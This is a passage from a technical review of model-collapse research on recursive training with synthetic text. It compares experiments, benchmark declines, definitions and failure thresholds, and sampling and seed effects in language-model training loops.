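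Rewriting by an unchanging model can therefore narrow the wording or keep producing new wording, depending largely on how the model picks its tokens. More varied sentences don't show that the content has survived. Geng and colleagues also apply a result from information theory, that passing two collections of text through the same rewriter can't make them easier to tell apart. Once a rewrite removes a detail, a later model can restore it only if it learned the detail elsewhere. This is possible in the loop with splits, because the model keeps its weights and was once trained on the original.

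Alternating between two differently worded prompts, or between GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, reduced repetition somewhat, but some sentences still recurred. Changing prompts produced more distinct sentences than using a single prompt. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly within 50 rounds, though individual sentences within them often did. The training texts in a recursive experiment are more like these paragraphs than single sentences, so a check for identical documents could miss much of the repetition.

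At every generation, Gu and colleagues discard the old synthetic text and prompt the latest model with the same real passages, so each synthetic text is only one step away from human writing. Errors can build up in the models but not through repeated rewriting of a passage. This loop and the one with splits would both count as "regenerating the synthetic data", but only the one with splits lets a text drift from its source over several rounds.

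### Results on grammar and common sense

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues scored their models on standard tests that have no direct connection to WikiText. BLiMP measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description. Guessing would score 50 percent on BLiMP and 25 percent on HellaSwag. The table shows the results for models trained on WikiText with the ordinary training loss.

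| Stage | LLaMA, BLiMP | LLaMA, HellaSwag | Gemma, BLiMP | Gemma, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.1% | 58.5% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 52.3% | 67.0% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 49.2% | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 66.8% | 47.1% | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 45.7% | 61.2% | 52.4% |

LLaMA lost almost half of its advantage over random guessing on BLiMP and more than a third on HellaSwag. The models also did worse on a test of facts from the first split, the text they had rewritten most often. A fourth test, of school mathematics problems, is uninformative because both models scored below 3 percent from the start.

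The researchers repeated the experiment on a mixture of WikiText, HellaSwag and mathematics problems. HellaSwag scores fell by 11.1 points for LLaMA and 11.6 for Gemma, about as much as in the experiment with WikiText alone, even though the corpus now contained HellaSwag material. BLiMP scores fell by only 4.2 points for LLaMA and 2.1 for Gemma.

The HellaSwag decline is more convincing than the BLiMP decline because the HellaSwag score fell at every stage for both models on both datasets, which is very unlikely to be chance. BLiMP scores are noisier: LLaMA gained 4.3 points between stages 4 and 5 on WikiText, and Gemma gained 3.9 between the same stages on the mixture. The overall BLiMP drops on the mixture are therefore no larger than the fluctuations.

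Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues propose slowing the decline with truncated cross-entropy, a training loss that ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Models tend to generate tokens they consider likely, so this mostly removes machine-written material from the training signal. In the WikiText experiment, LLaMA scored 48.4 percent on HellaSwag at stage 6 with this loss, higher than with the ordinary loss. But it was already ahead on this test before any synthetic text entered the corpus. Its score fell 13.4 points from 61.8 percent, slightly more than the 12.8 points it lost with the ordinary loss.

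The paper's other experiments, on Gaussian mixtures and small images of digits, replace all the data with new samples at every generation. The evidence on rewriting earlier text while adding new text therefore comes only from the two language models.

### The missing control

Neither the main results nor the appendices include a run in which the corpus grows on the same schedule but the old splits stay as people wrote them. All the comparisons are between training losses on rewritten text. Without this control, at least three explanations for the falling scores remain:

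- The rewritten text may have taught the models errors.
- Training on a narrow set of texts may have made the models forget some of what they had learned from the wider web.
- Six successive rounds of training, each on a larger corpus, may have disturbed the weights whatever the text was.

The second explanation is plausible because the models must have acquired most of their common sense before this training. A sixth of WikiText could not have taught them to complete descriptions of everyday scenes. The choice of loss changed LLaMA's HellaSwag score by 3.3 points at stage 1, when all the text was human, so ordinary training on Wikipedia clearly affects this score. But forgetting caused by a narrow corpus should have been milder on the mixed dataset, and the HellaSwag decline was hardly smaller there. Rewriting probably caused some of the decline, but the published scores don't show how much.

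Rewriting would explain nearly all of the decline on HellaSwag if a model trained on untouched splits stayed near 58 percent, but little of it if that model also fell to around 46 percent. The control could also reveal damage hidden by an overall improvement. In the bell-curve calculation, random error falls from 1 to 0.58 by stage 6 with rewriting, but it would have fallen to 0.17 with untouched splits. A second control, in which the first model does all the rewriting, would separate the drift of the text from the decline of the model.

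In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) compared a related loop with training on real text. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a model family whose original training data is public. In each round, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued training on those tokens alone. As a control, the researchers trained the same starting models on a billion tokens of real text with identical settings. The table shows HellaSwag scores and the average over six tests after one round.

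| Model | Score | Before | After its own text | After real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HellaSwag | 81.3 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| 7B | Average | 59.9 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| 13B | HellaSwag | 84.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| 13B | Average | 65.3 | 64.5 | 65.3 |

A before-and-after comparison suggests that synthetic text did the smaller model almost no harm. The model scored 0.9 points lower on average with synthetic text than with real text. These differences are small, and the paper elsewhere reports 81.1 instead of 81.5 for what appears to be the same setting. The real text also came from the corpus for the second phase of OLMo-2's training, so some of the gap may be due to better text selection. Still, the result makes it less likely that continued training always lowers such scores.

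After three rounds of training on their own unprompted text, the OLMo-2 models had lost 0.4 and 1.5 points on HellaSwag. LLaMA lost 9.3 points over its first three rounds of rewriting, although its corpus always included some fresh human text. The difference can't be attributed to rewriting, because the OLMo-2 models are much larger and a billion tokens is little compared with their earlier training. But it suggests that the steep fall in the small models is a poor predictor of how fast larger ones would decline.

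Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tie synthetic text to human writing, as Gu and colleagues do. In some runs, each generated text continued 64 tokens of human text. They used GPT-4o to compare samples of synthetic and original text. When the 7B model generated text without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the original in 86 percent of cases in the first round and 98 percent in the third. With the human openings, these figures were 79 and 84 percent. The average test score after three rounds was nearly the same, at 58.6 without a prompt and 59.0 with one. The quality of individual texts may therefore be a poor predictor of how they affect the next model.

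A shared testbed would make the missing comparison easier to run. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues (*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*) are developing software that automates the whole training loop and lets researchers choose between designs in a configuration file. In their experiments, they continued training existing language models. Accuracy fell consistently when the share of synthetic data was high, and selecting that data more realistically only partly reduced the decline.

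## Failure thresholds and time to failure

A falling score shows that models are getting worse, but to decide whether and when they have failed, researchers have to choose a score, a test set, a threshold and a horizon, which is the last generation they examine. They also need a reference score, which is usually the first model's but can be that of a model trained on real data alone. Changing any of these choices can change whether the same models count as having failed.

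### One set of losses, several verdicts

Which designs count as failing depends on the threshold. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' TinyStories runs with the 9-million-parameter model, the test loss rose between generations 1 and 4 by 0.58 under replacement and by 0.36 under size-matched replacement, and it fell by 0.07 under accumulation. If a design fails when its loss has risen by more than a set limit at generation 4, both replacement designs fail at a limit of 0.3, only the replacement design without size matching fails at 0.5, and none fails at 0.6.

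| Limit on the rise in loss | Perplexity at the limit | Replacement | Size-matched replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times the first model's | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | fails | passes | passes |
| 0.69 | 2 times | passes | passes | passes |

With a horizon of ten generations, replacement would fail at every limit in the table, because its loss had risen by 1.09 by then.

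Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on which model its loss is compared with. In the runs on a fifth of TinyStories, the loss under accumulation fell from 2.56 to 2.28, so accumulation meets any limit on the increase in loss from the first model. But a model that made three passes over the real stories alone scored 1.99. Accumulation is 0.29 worse than that model, so it barely meets a limit of 0.3 and fails stricter ones.

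### Eight definitions of model collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the eight definitions they found into three families, which concern the loss on real data, the shape of the distribution the model has learned, and the value of additional training data.

| Family | Definition | The models have collapsed if |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on real data | Catastrophic increase | the loss rises quickly and severely |
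| | Any increase | the loss is higher than with real data alone |
| | Divergence | the loss grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the distribution | Collapsing variance | the outputs become nearly identical |
| | Lost or merged modes | distinct kinds of data disappear or blur together |
| | Lost tails | rare data disappear |
| | Hallucinated data | the models produce things that the real distribution does not contain |
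| Value of more data | Changed scaling law | extra data no longer improves the model at the rate expected of real data |

Papers that use the "catastrophic" definition often don't state how large an increase counts as catastrophic. The "divergence" definition is precise, but no finite experiment can establish that a loss diverges. The definition also counts a loss that grows extremely slowly as collapse, but not one that triples and then stays there.

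A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' study, which defines early collapse as the loss of tails and late collapse as the merging of modes, but whose proof about repeated Gaussian fitting shows that the expected error diverges. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error diverges because the estimated mean moves away from the true one, not because the variance shrinks.

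Even this divergence would not be visible in a typical run. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the mean in each run eventually settles at a finite value, because the shrinking variance makes its steps ever smaller. The expected squared error still grows by the same amount every generation, but only because of rare runs in which the variance becomes very large.

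The language experiment in the same 2023 paper counts as collapse under another definition, "hallucinated data", because later models wrote sequences that the first model would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues see no divergence, lost tails or merged modes in it. As they read its plot, perplexity rose at first and then fell to a plateau 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. They recommend describing a "model collapse profile" of the kinds of damage that occurred, instead of giving a single verdict.

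### The dispute over a plateau

The best-known disagreement is over an experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues trained face generators on an accumulating corpus. The error, measured by FID, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues interpreted this as an inevitable decline that the real images only delayed, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the plot as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

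Schaeffer and colleagues trace the disagreement to definitions, since the first team counted any increase in error as collapse and the second counted only divergence. Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain in a footnote that Alemohammad and colleagues' term covers models that drift from the real data without diverging. But the definitions they use for their own experiments overlap. They define collapse as "notably worsening error" and avoiding it as bounded error, and an error that doubles and then stays flat fits both.

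The plot does not fully support either conclusion. Calling the decline inevitable suggests that the images keep getting worse, but they stopped getting worse after the fifth generation. Saying that accumulation avoids collapse assumes that the plateau continues beyond the end of the run and that a score twice as bad as the first model's does not count as collapse.

A later paper led by Alemohammad, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, offers better terms. It calls degradation "mitigated" if performance levels off below the first model's, and "prevented" if later models are at least as good as the first in the long run. By these definitions, degradation in the face experiment was mitigated but not prevented, which both sides could accept. However, *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) still summarizes the original study as showing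 that any loop without fresh data ultimately collapses, and doesn't mention the plateau.

### A test of retained facts

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues set an explicit failure threshold for their loop, in which the latest model rewrites all the old text. They scored the model with a knowledge-retention test. For each paragraph of the original text, they wrote five questions, each with a context, a true continuation and a false one. The model answers correctly if it gives the true continuation the higher probability. One context introduces *South of Heaven*, an album by the metal band Slayer. The true continuation calls it the band's second collaboration with the producer Rick Rubin, and the false one calls it the first.

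Guessing would score 50 percent, so the researchers set the failure threshold at 75 percent, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. They apply it to questions about the first split, the part of the dataset that the loop rewrites most often. The table shows LLaMA's scores on WikiText with the standard training loss and with the truncated loss, which ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently.

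| Rewrites of the first split so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split, standard loss | 80.3% | 77.9% | 73.7% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| First split, truncated loss | 81.5% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 74.8% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| All six splits, standard loss | 64.0% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 69.2% |

The score crosses 75 percent between the first and second rewrites with the standard loss, and it is just below 75 percent after three rewrites with the truncated loss.

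With the standard loss, the score on all six splits together rose from 64.0 to 69.2 percent, although the same model lost about 12 points on BLiMP and 13 on HellaSwag. The total rose because the first model had trained on only one split, and each later stage added facts from a new one. These gains outweighed what the models forgot, so a researcher who applied a failure rule to the total score would have found steady improvement.

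The total also suggests that 50 percent is too low a floor. If the six sets of questions are equally large, the first model must have scored about 61 percent on the five splits it had not yet trained on. It may have remembered some of these facts from its original training on web text, or the false continuations may have sounded less plausible. The midpoint between 61 percent and the first model's 80 percent is about 70.5 percent, and the standard-loss model falls below it only after the third rewrite. Its final score of 64 percent is only about 3 points above the first model's score on the five untrained splits, so most of the benefit of training on the first split had gone by then.

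### Generations or tokens

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues call the point at which the score falls below 75 percent the *time to failure*. In their abstract, they report that models trained with the truncated loss tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse, while in their conclusion they report a gain in operational lifetime of over 1.7 times.

The two figures probably describe the same result in different units. If the score falls linearly between rewrites, it reaches 75 percent after 1.69 rewrites with the standard loss and 2.89 with the truncated loss, a ratio of 1.7. But each stage contains one more split of synthetic text than the one before, so the models had trained on about 2.4 and 5.7 synthetic splits by the time they failed, a ratio of 2.4. The paper's main text defines time to failure in retraining tokens, while its appendix defines it in generations but still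 gives 2.3.

Either tokens or generations can be a reasonable unit. Tokens are more useful for estimating how much synthetic text a training method can tolerate, and generations for estimating how many model releases it would take for the damage to appear.

Interpolation makes the result look more precise than it is, because no model exists at 1.69 rewrites. If we count only whole generations, the first models to fall below the threshold appear after two and three rewrites, and the ratio is 1.5. If the truncated-loss model had scored 0.2 points higher after the third rewrite, it would have failed after the fourth instead, and the ratio would be 2.

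Moving the failure line changes the ratio even more. The next table uses the same scores and the same interpolation.

| Failure line | Rewrites until failure, standard loss | Rewrites until failure, truncated loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 65% | 4.7 | not within five rewrites | – |

The ratio of failure times is 10 because the standard-loss model starts only 0.3 points above the 80 percent threshold. The ratio can be very large when one model starts near the threshold, even if the two curves are close together.

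The result also varies between models and datasets. With the line at 75 percent, the paper's scores give these times:

| Model and dataset | Standard loss | Truncated loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, WikiText | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemma, WikiText | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA, mixed dataset | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, mixed dataset | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The truncated loss delays failure in three of the four cases. With LLaMA on the mixed dataset, failure comes slightly sooner, but the truncated loss scores higher than the standard loss after every later rewrite. The headline figure comes from one of these four cases, and the full curves are better evidence that the method helps.

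A score can also recover after it falls below the failure threshold. The researchers tested another loss, focal loss, which reduces the influence of confident predictions without ignoring them entirely. With this loss, LLaMA's score on the mixed dataset dropped to 74.9 percent after the second rewrite, rose to 75.5 after the third and fell to 70.4 after the fourth. The time to failure is about 2.0 rewrites if the first crossing counts and 3.1 if the last one does.

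### How long a word survives

Suresh and colleagues calculate how long individual words last under replacement. Like Seddik and colleagues, they use a table of word frequencies in which a word missing from one corpus never returns, but they track each word rather than the time until only one is left.

If a word occurs c times in the original corpus, its count in the next one varies randomly around c, and the chance that it doesn't appear at all is about e^(−c). A word that occurs once therefore has about a 63 percent chance of surviving the first round. Suresh and colleagues proved that the chance of surviving k rounds is at least 1 − e^(−c/k). Their more precise formula, which closely matched their simulations, gives the following chances of survival.

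| Occurrences in the original corpus | Still present after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% | 18% |

A word's survival time is roughly proportional to its count, c. For fairly common words, the chance of survival drops to one half after about 2.9 × c rounds. A larger corpus protects a word only by containing more occurrences of it.

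Whether collapse is fast or slow depends on which words the test covers. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time, which is true of relatively frequent words and phrases. But a word that occurs only once will more likely than not disappear within two rounds, and in natural text a large part of the vocabulary occurs only once or twice.

They also used WikiText-2 to train simple language models that predict each word from the few words before it, and sampled a million tokens in each generation. Their formulas still described the loss of vocabulary well, although the proofs cover only single-word frequencies.

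### The probability of losing a rare category

Repeated runs of the same experiment fail at different times, so a single time to failure does not describe them all. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) instead estimates the probability that a model has lost a rare kind of data by a fixed generation.

In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, the common category is T-shirts and the rare one is bags. Each corpus has 128 images, some fresh real ones and the rest from the latest model. A classifier identifies the bags, and those it classifies with particular confidence form a *core* of typical bags. A run fails if, after six rounds of retraining, the core's share of the model's output is less than half its share of the real data. Zhang and colleagues accept a failure probability of up to 20 percent. In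 some runs, they add random noise to the synthetic images before training the next model on them.

| Fresh real images per corpus | Noise | Runs | Failed | 95% interval | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 128 | no | 192 | 42% | 33–53% | 35% |
| 72 of 128 | no | 576 | 9% | 6–13% | 11% |
| 72 of 128 | yes | 192 | 35% | 25–46% | 35% |
| 112 of 128 | yes | 576 | 8% | 5–12% | 10% |

A few runs give little information about the failure rate. With eight fresh images per corpus, 42 percent of runs failed, but at that rate three runs would all pass about one time in five. Even with 192 runs, the interval is about 20 points wide.

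An average can hide failures too. With 72 fresh images and added noise, the core kept an average of 57 percent of its original share after six rounds, which is above the failure line, but more than a third of the runs fell below it. The choice of score matters just as much, because a simple count of bags would have shown no loss in the same setting. The classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, since the noise had made some T-shirts look like bags to it, while making the real bags less typical.

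Training hundreds of complete chains for every setting would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues forecast the failure rate from single generations:

1. They train many separate models on corpora with different numbers of rare items, and measure how much of the rare category and its core each model reproduces.
2. From these shares, they calculate the probability of each possible number of rare items in the next corpus. This step is exact, because the numbers of real and synthetic items are fixed.
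3. They repeat the calculation for six generations and add up the probabilities of all outcomes below the failure line.

The same single-generation models can be used with other failure thresholds, and Zhang and colleagues also tested thresholds of a quarter and three quarters of the original share. In the image experiments without noise, the forecasts were off by about 4 percentage points after 5,694 training runs, while estimates interpolated from complete chains were off by 6.4 points after 18,816 runs.

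The method assumes that a model's response to a given number of rare items stays about the same from one generation to the next. On simple two-dimensional data, the method worked for nine of ten kinds of generative model, with average errors between 2.6 and 5.7 points. The exception was a standard version of DDIM, a diffusion model that generates without fresh randomness at each step. Forecasts for this model were off by 16 points because outliers built up over the generations, reaching 47 percent of its output on the rare side by the sixth round. A forecast based on single generations can therefore miss damage that develops slowly.

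Zhang and colleagues check for failure only at the sixth round, so a run that drops below the failure threshold earlier and then recovers, as the focal-loss model does, counts as a success.

### Runs that fail late or never

Failure times vary widely even in the simplest loop. In Xu and colleagues' simulation of repeated Gaussian fitting, about a tenth of runs had a variance below 0.05 after 100 generations. Half the runs would fall below that level by about generation 300 and nine tenths by about generation 820, according to a rough calculation from the same set-up. Failure times from two single runs could easily differ by a factor of five.

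Suresh and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability that the spread is still above a given level, and concluded from it that the time to collapse grows in proportion to the sample size. But the limit is loose. For Xu and colleagues' threshold, it is still above 100 percent at generation 500, when most runs have already failed.

Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that, for linear regression and Gaussian fitting, collapse is almost certain unless the data grows fast enough or researchers keep earlier data. If they keep it, the error can level off below the threshold, so there may be no failure time.

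The regression formulas show how sharp this boundary is. The table gives the first generation at which the expected error exceeds a chosen multiple of the first model's error.

| Failure line | Replacement | Size-matched replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1.6 times | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| 1.64 times | 2 | 3 | 203 |
| 1.65 times | 2 | 3 | never |
| 5 times | 6 | 83 | never |

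Under accumulation, the error levels off at about 1.645 times its original value. Raising the failure threshold from 1.64 to 1.65 therefore changes the time to failure from 203 generations to infinity. For a loss that levels off, the plateau's height is much more informative than the time to failure.

A ten-generation experiment can't show whether a run that hasn't failed would fail later or never. With a failure threshold of 1.6, a run under accumulation would show no failure by generation ten, even though its error crosses the threshold at generation 22. Researchers should record such a run as lasting more than ten generations. If they average only the runs that failed, or enter this one as exactly ten, they will underestimate the typical time to failure. Reporting the fraction of runs that have failed by each generation avoids both mistakes and works even if some runs would never fail.

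## How the training and text-generation procedure can distort results

Two research teams can get different results if they train their models or generate text from them differently, even when they fill their corpora by the same rule, match them for size as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did, and apply the same failure threshold.

### Restarting or continuing

Damage can pass from one generation to the next through the text, the weights or both. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start each model from random weights in their language experiments, and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* restarts each generation from the same base model, so in both studies only the text can carry damage forward. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues keep training one model, so damage to its weights can build up too.

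In January 2026, Gu and colleagues directly compared restarting training with continuing it, using two 50-generation loops with OPT-125m that were otherwise identical. In each generation, the latest model generated continuations of about 1,000 short passages of technical documentation, and the next model trained on them for five epochs. The real-data share was zero in both runs.

The main score measures the variety of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. It is the sum of the logarithms of the answers' spread in 384 directions of meaning. The table shows how much the score has changed from the base model.

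| Generation | Restart from base | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 8 | −159 | −483 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

By the end, the typical spread, averaged over the 384 directions, had fallen to about 67 percent of its original value in the restarted chain and to 2 percent in the continued one. Nearly all of the restarted chain's decline came in the first eight generations, although Gu and colleagues describe it as gradual.

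The size of the gap depends on when and how researchers measure it. An experiment that stopped after five generations would have found no difference, and at generation 35 the continued chain was only twice as far from the base model as the restarted one. The fraction of distinct word pairs in the answers fell by 54 percent with restarts and by 64 percent without, a much smaller contrast. A second, more conservative score reverses the order, at −142 for restarting and −2 for continuing. The researchers attribute this reversal to the score's worst-case assumptions, which can mask a real loss of variety. They also ran each chain only once.

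### Forgetting that looks like collapse

Continued training can make a model worse even if all the text is human-written. Training on new data can overwrite weights that the model uses for older tasks. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how language models lose general knowledge and reasoning skills in this way after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Xie and Hu distinguish this forgetting from model collapse, but in a continued loop both can lower the same scores.

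By generation 50, Gu and colleagues' continued model had made 250 passes over text about software, while the restarted model had made five. A third chain that continued training on real documentation for the same number of steps would show how much variety the model loses when none of the text is synthetic. Without that chain, the gap between −151 and −1,537 shows the effect of carrying weights forward in an all-synthetic loop, but not how much of that effect the synthetic text caused.

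Inheriting weights can also help, depending on the test. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) ran OPT-125m for ten generations with 30 percent fresh real data, either inheriting the previous generation's weights or restarting each time. One test used abstracts of research papers written after OPT's original training. On rare words, the restarted chains had a loss 0.48 above that of a chain trained only on real abstracts, and the inheriting chains were 0.83 above it. On the other test, which used 2,000 invented facts about where fictional people live, the inheriting chains answered 65 percent correctly and the restarted ones 19 percent, because inherited weights can retain facts that the current corpus no longer states.

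With half the data fresh, the inheriting chains knew 81 percent of the facts, while chains trained entirely on fresh data knew 55 percent. The all-fresh chains knew little more than a first model does, so they had apparently restarted every time. The gap may therefore reflect inheritance rather than a benefit of synthetic data. All-fresh chains that inherited their weights might have done better still, but Le included none among the experiment's 105 chains. The advantage of inheritance also shrank when the facts changed. When 40 percent of the people moved house between generations, inheriting models gave an outdated city for 21 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for restarted models.

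In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that restarted and inheriting chains of StableLM-2-1.6B matched in repetition and perplexity at the third generation of synthetic training, and that the inheriting chain stayed level until the fifth. Restarting and inheriting also gave similar results in the first five generations of the SIGMA experiment.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Restarting from a pretrained model removes one confound but adds another, because the base model learned from a huge amount of human text and every restart reintroduces that knowledge. The model can therefore still draw on information from real data even when the training corpus contains none.

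Le estimated the size of this effect by calculating how many rare words would survive if each corpus were a random sample of words from the last one. For simple word-counting models trained from scratch, the calculation was correct to within 3 percentage points. OPT-125m, restarted from its pretrained weights and trained on its own output, kept 59 percent of its rare words after ten generations, while the calculation predicted 33 percent. The pretrained weights most likely caused the difference, because OPT had seen these words many times before the loop began.

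Pretraining on related text can make an all-synthetic loop look safer than it is. Researchers can avoid this by training from random weights, which is expensive for large models, or by testing on material that the base model can't have seen, such as Le's recent abstracts and invented facts. Such material keeps the model from relying on answers it learned in pretraining, although each restart from the base model still restores its general language ability.

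### Temperature and other sampling rules

A language model's output depends on both its probabilities and how researchers choose to pick tokens from them. The most common setting is temperature (T). The program raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and lower values favour likely tokens. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.3 changes them to about 99 and 1 percent.

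Generating text at a temperature below 1 sharpens a model's probabilities. The next model learns the sharper probabilities, and generation sharpens them again. Even a mild setting compounds when each new synthetic corpus replaces the last. If every model learned its corpus perfectly, nine rounds at a temperature of 0.9 would have the same effect as one round at about 0.39.

In the TinyStories experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both settings with their 9-million-parameter model.

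| Design | Generation | Loss at temperature 1.0 | Loss at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4 | 2.39 | 5.82 |
| Replacement | 10 | 2.91 | 9.85 |
| Accumulation | 4 | 1.74 | 1.75 |

A loss of 9.85 corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with 18 at a temperature of 1. Most of the damage in the low-temperature run therefore came from the combination of the sampling rule and replacement. Part of the increase may reflect overconfidence rather than lost knowledge. If a word's predicted probability falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, the loss when that word appears rises from 1.6 to 4.6, even if the model still ranks the word second. Researchers could check for this by rescaling each model's probabilities to fit a small set of real text before scoring the model.

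Losses under accumulation are nearly identical because a model trained on the mixture can still predict real stories well. Suppose a quarter of the stories are real and a model fits the mixture perfectly. It then gives each real story at least a quarter of the probability that a perfect model of the real stories would, which adds at most ln 4, or 1.39, to the loss for the whole story. Over 200 tokens, that is only 0.007 per token. The increase is small because the opening of a story helps the model identify which kind it is and adjust its predictions. But if researchers use the model to generate stories without a prompt, three quarters of its output will resemble the low-temperature stories. Test loss can therefore stay almost the same even when the output of an accumulating loop changes a lot.

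Temperature can still affect the loss when old data stays in the corpus. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) reports an accumulation experiment with an LSTM, an older kind of language model. Validation loss rose by 0.0087 per generation at temperature 0.7 and by about 0.0001 at 1.0. The faster rise would add only about 0.03 over three generations, so it could easily go unnoticed in a run as short as the TinyStories one.

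Beam search and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, involve less randomness than ordinary sampling. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared six decoding methods in an all-synthetic loop and found that these two caused the worst degradation. The paper excluded both from its later experiments because the collapse they cause is unrealistic. Shumailov and colleagues generated their Wikipedia text with beam search, so their results probably overstate how fast the same model would decline with ordinary sampling.

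Sampling at a temperature of 1 can still be biased. Gu and colleagues used this temperature with a rule that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95 percent, which removes some of the rarest words at every generation. A test of recursion alone would use a temperature of 1 with no cut-off and add other sampling rules as separate conditions.

### Random numbers that repeat

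Liu and Han found another source of damage in the random numbers used for sampling. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, researchers can set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. If they set one seed for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same draws at the same position in the text. Some words are then chosen by chance in many texts at once. Fine-tuning on these texts makes those words more likely, and if the next generation of the model uses the same seed, the same draws tend to select them again.

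To separate the two conditions, the researchers varied whether the prompts shared a seed and whether the same seed was reused at every generation. The table shows the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations of synthetic training. All the chains started at 0.98 or above.

| Seed shared by all prompts | Same seeds at every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
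|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| yes | no | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| no | yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| no | no | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Neither condition alone caused a fast loss of variety, but together they produced text in which one phrase appeared in nearly every sample. This collapse had little to do with the share of real data. It did not occur at a temperature of 0.7, so in this case a lower temperature preserved variety.

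The problem may affect published results. Liu and Han examined the code behind Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments and found that it sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seed. In one released batch from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, three quarters of the entries were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. If the batch held about 12,500 entries, those three quarters would contain about 165 different texts. Liu and Han don't claim that this explains Kazdan and colleagues' results, and they can't tell from their recount which copies the seed caused and which the model would have written anyway. Still, a corpus with so many copies is effectively much smaller than its nominal size.

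Giving each prompt its own seed fixes this problem, but three of the eight models that Liu and Han tested still became incoherent within three generations. In one of them, 93 percent of samples contained long runs of symbols, yet the uniqueness score stayed near 1.

### Free generation and prompts from real text

Some researchers have the model write from an empty prompt, while others give it a passage of real text to continue. Shumailov and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Hodel and West (*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, 2025) all use the same real passages as prompts in every generation.

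Real prompts keep the topics from drifting. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is about lighthouses. If a model writes 1,000 texts without prompts, each with the correct 1-in-1,000 chance of being about lighthouses, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of them is, and the next model may never write about lighthouses again. If each model instead continues the 1,000 real passages, one of its prompts is always about lighthouses. The continuations may get worse with each generation, but the topic stays in the data.

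The prompts also make the stated share of real data misleading. If researchers keep each 64-token prompt with its 64-token continuation, half of the supposedly synthetic corpus is real. Even if they remove the prompts, the continuations contain information from them. A model that has memorized a passage may reproduce the real sentences that come next, which are then labelled as synthetic. Overfitting could therefore make recursive training appear to degrade the model less.

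Some evidence suggests that free generation does more harm than generation from real prompts. In an all-synthetic loop with OPT-125m on WikiText-2, Le generated every text from an empty prompt, and perplexity rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations. Loss therefore rose by about 0.78, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 in Shumailov and colleagues' version with real prompts. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also differ in sampling method, corpus size, number of passes and whether the weights carry over. In a closer comparison with a larger model, Nakamura and colleagues found that real openings improved the generated texts but hardly changed the average test score after three rounds.

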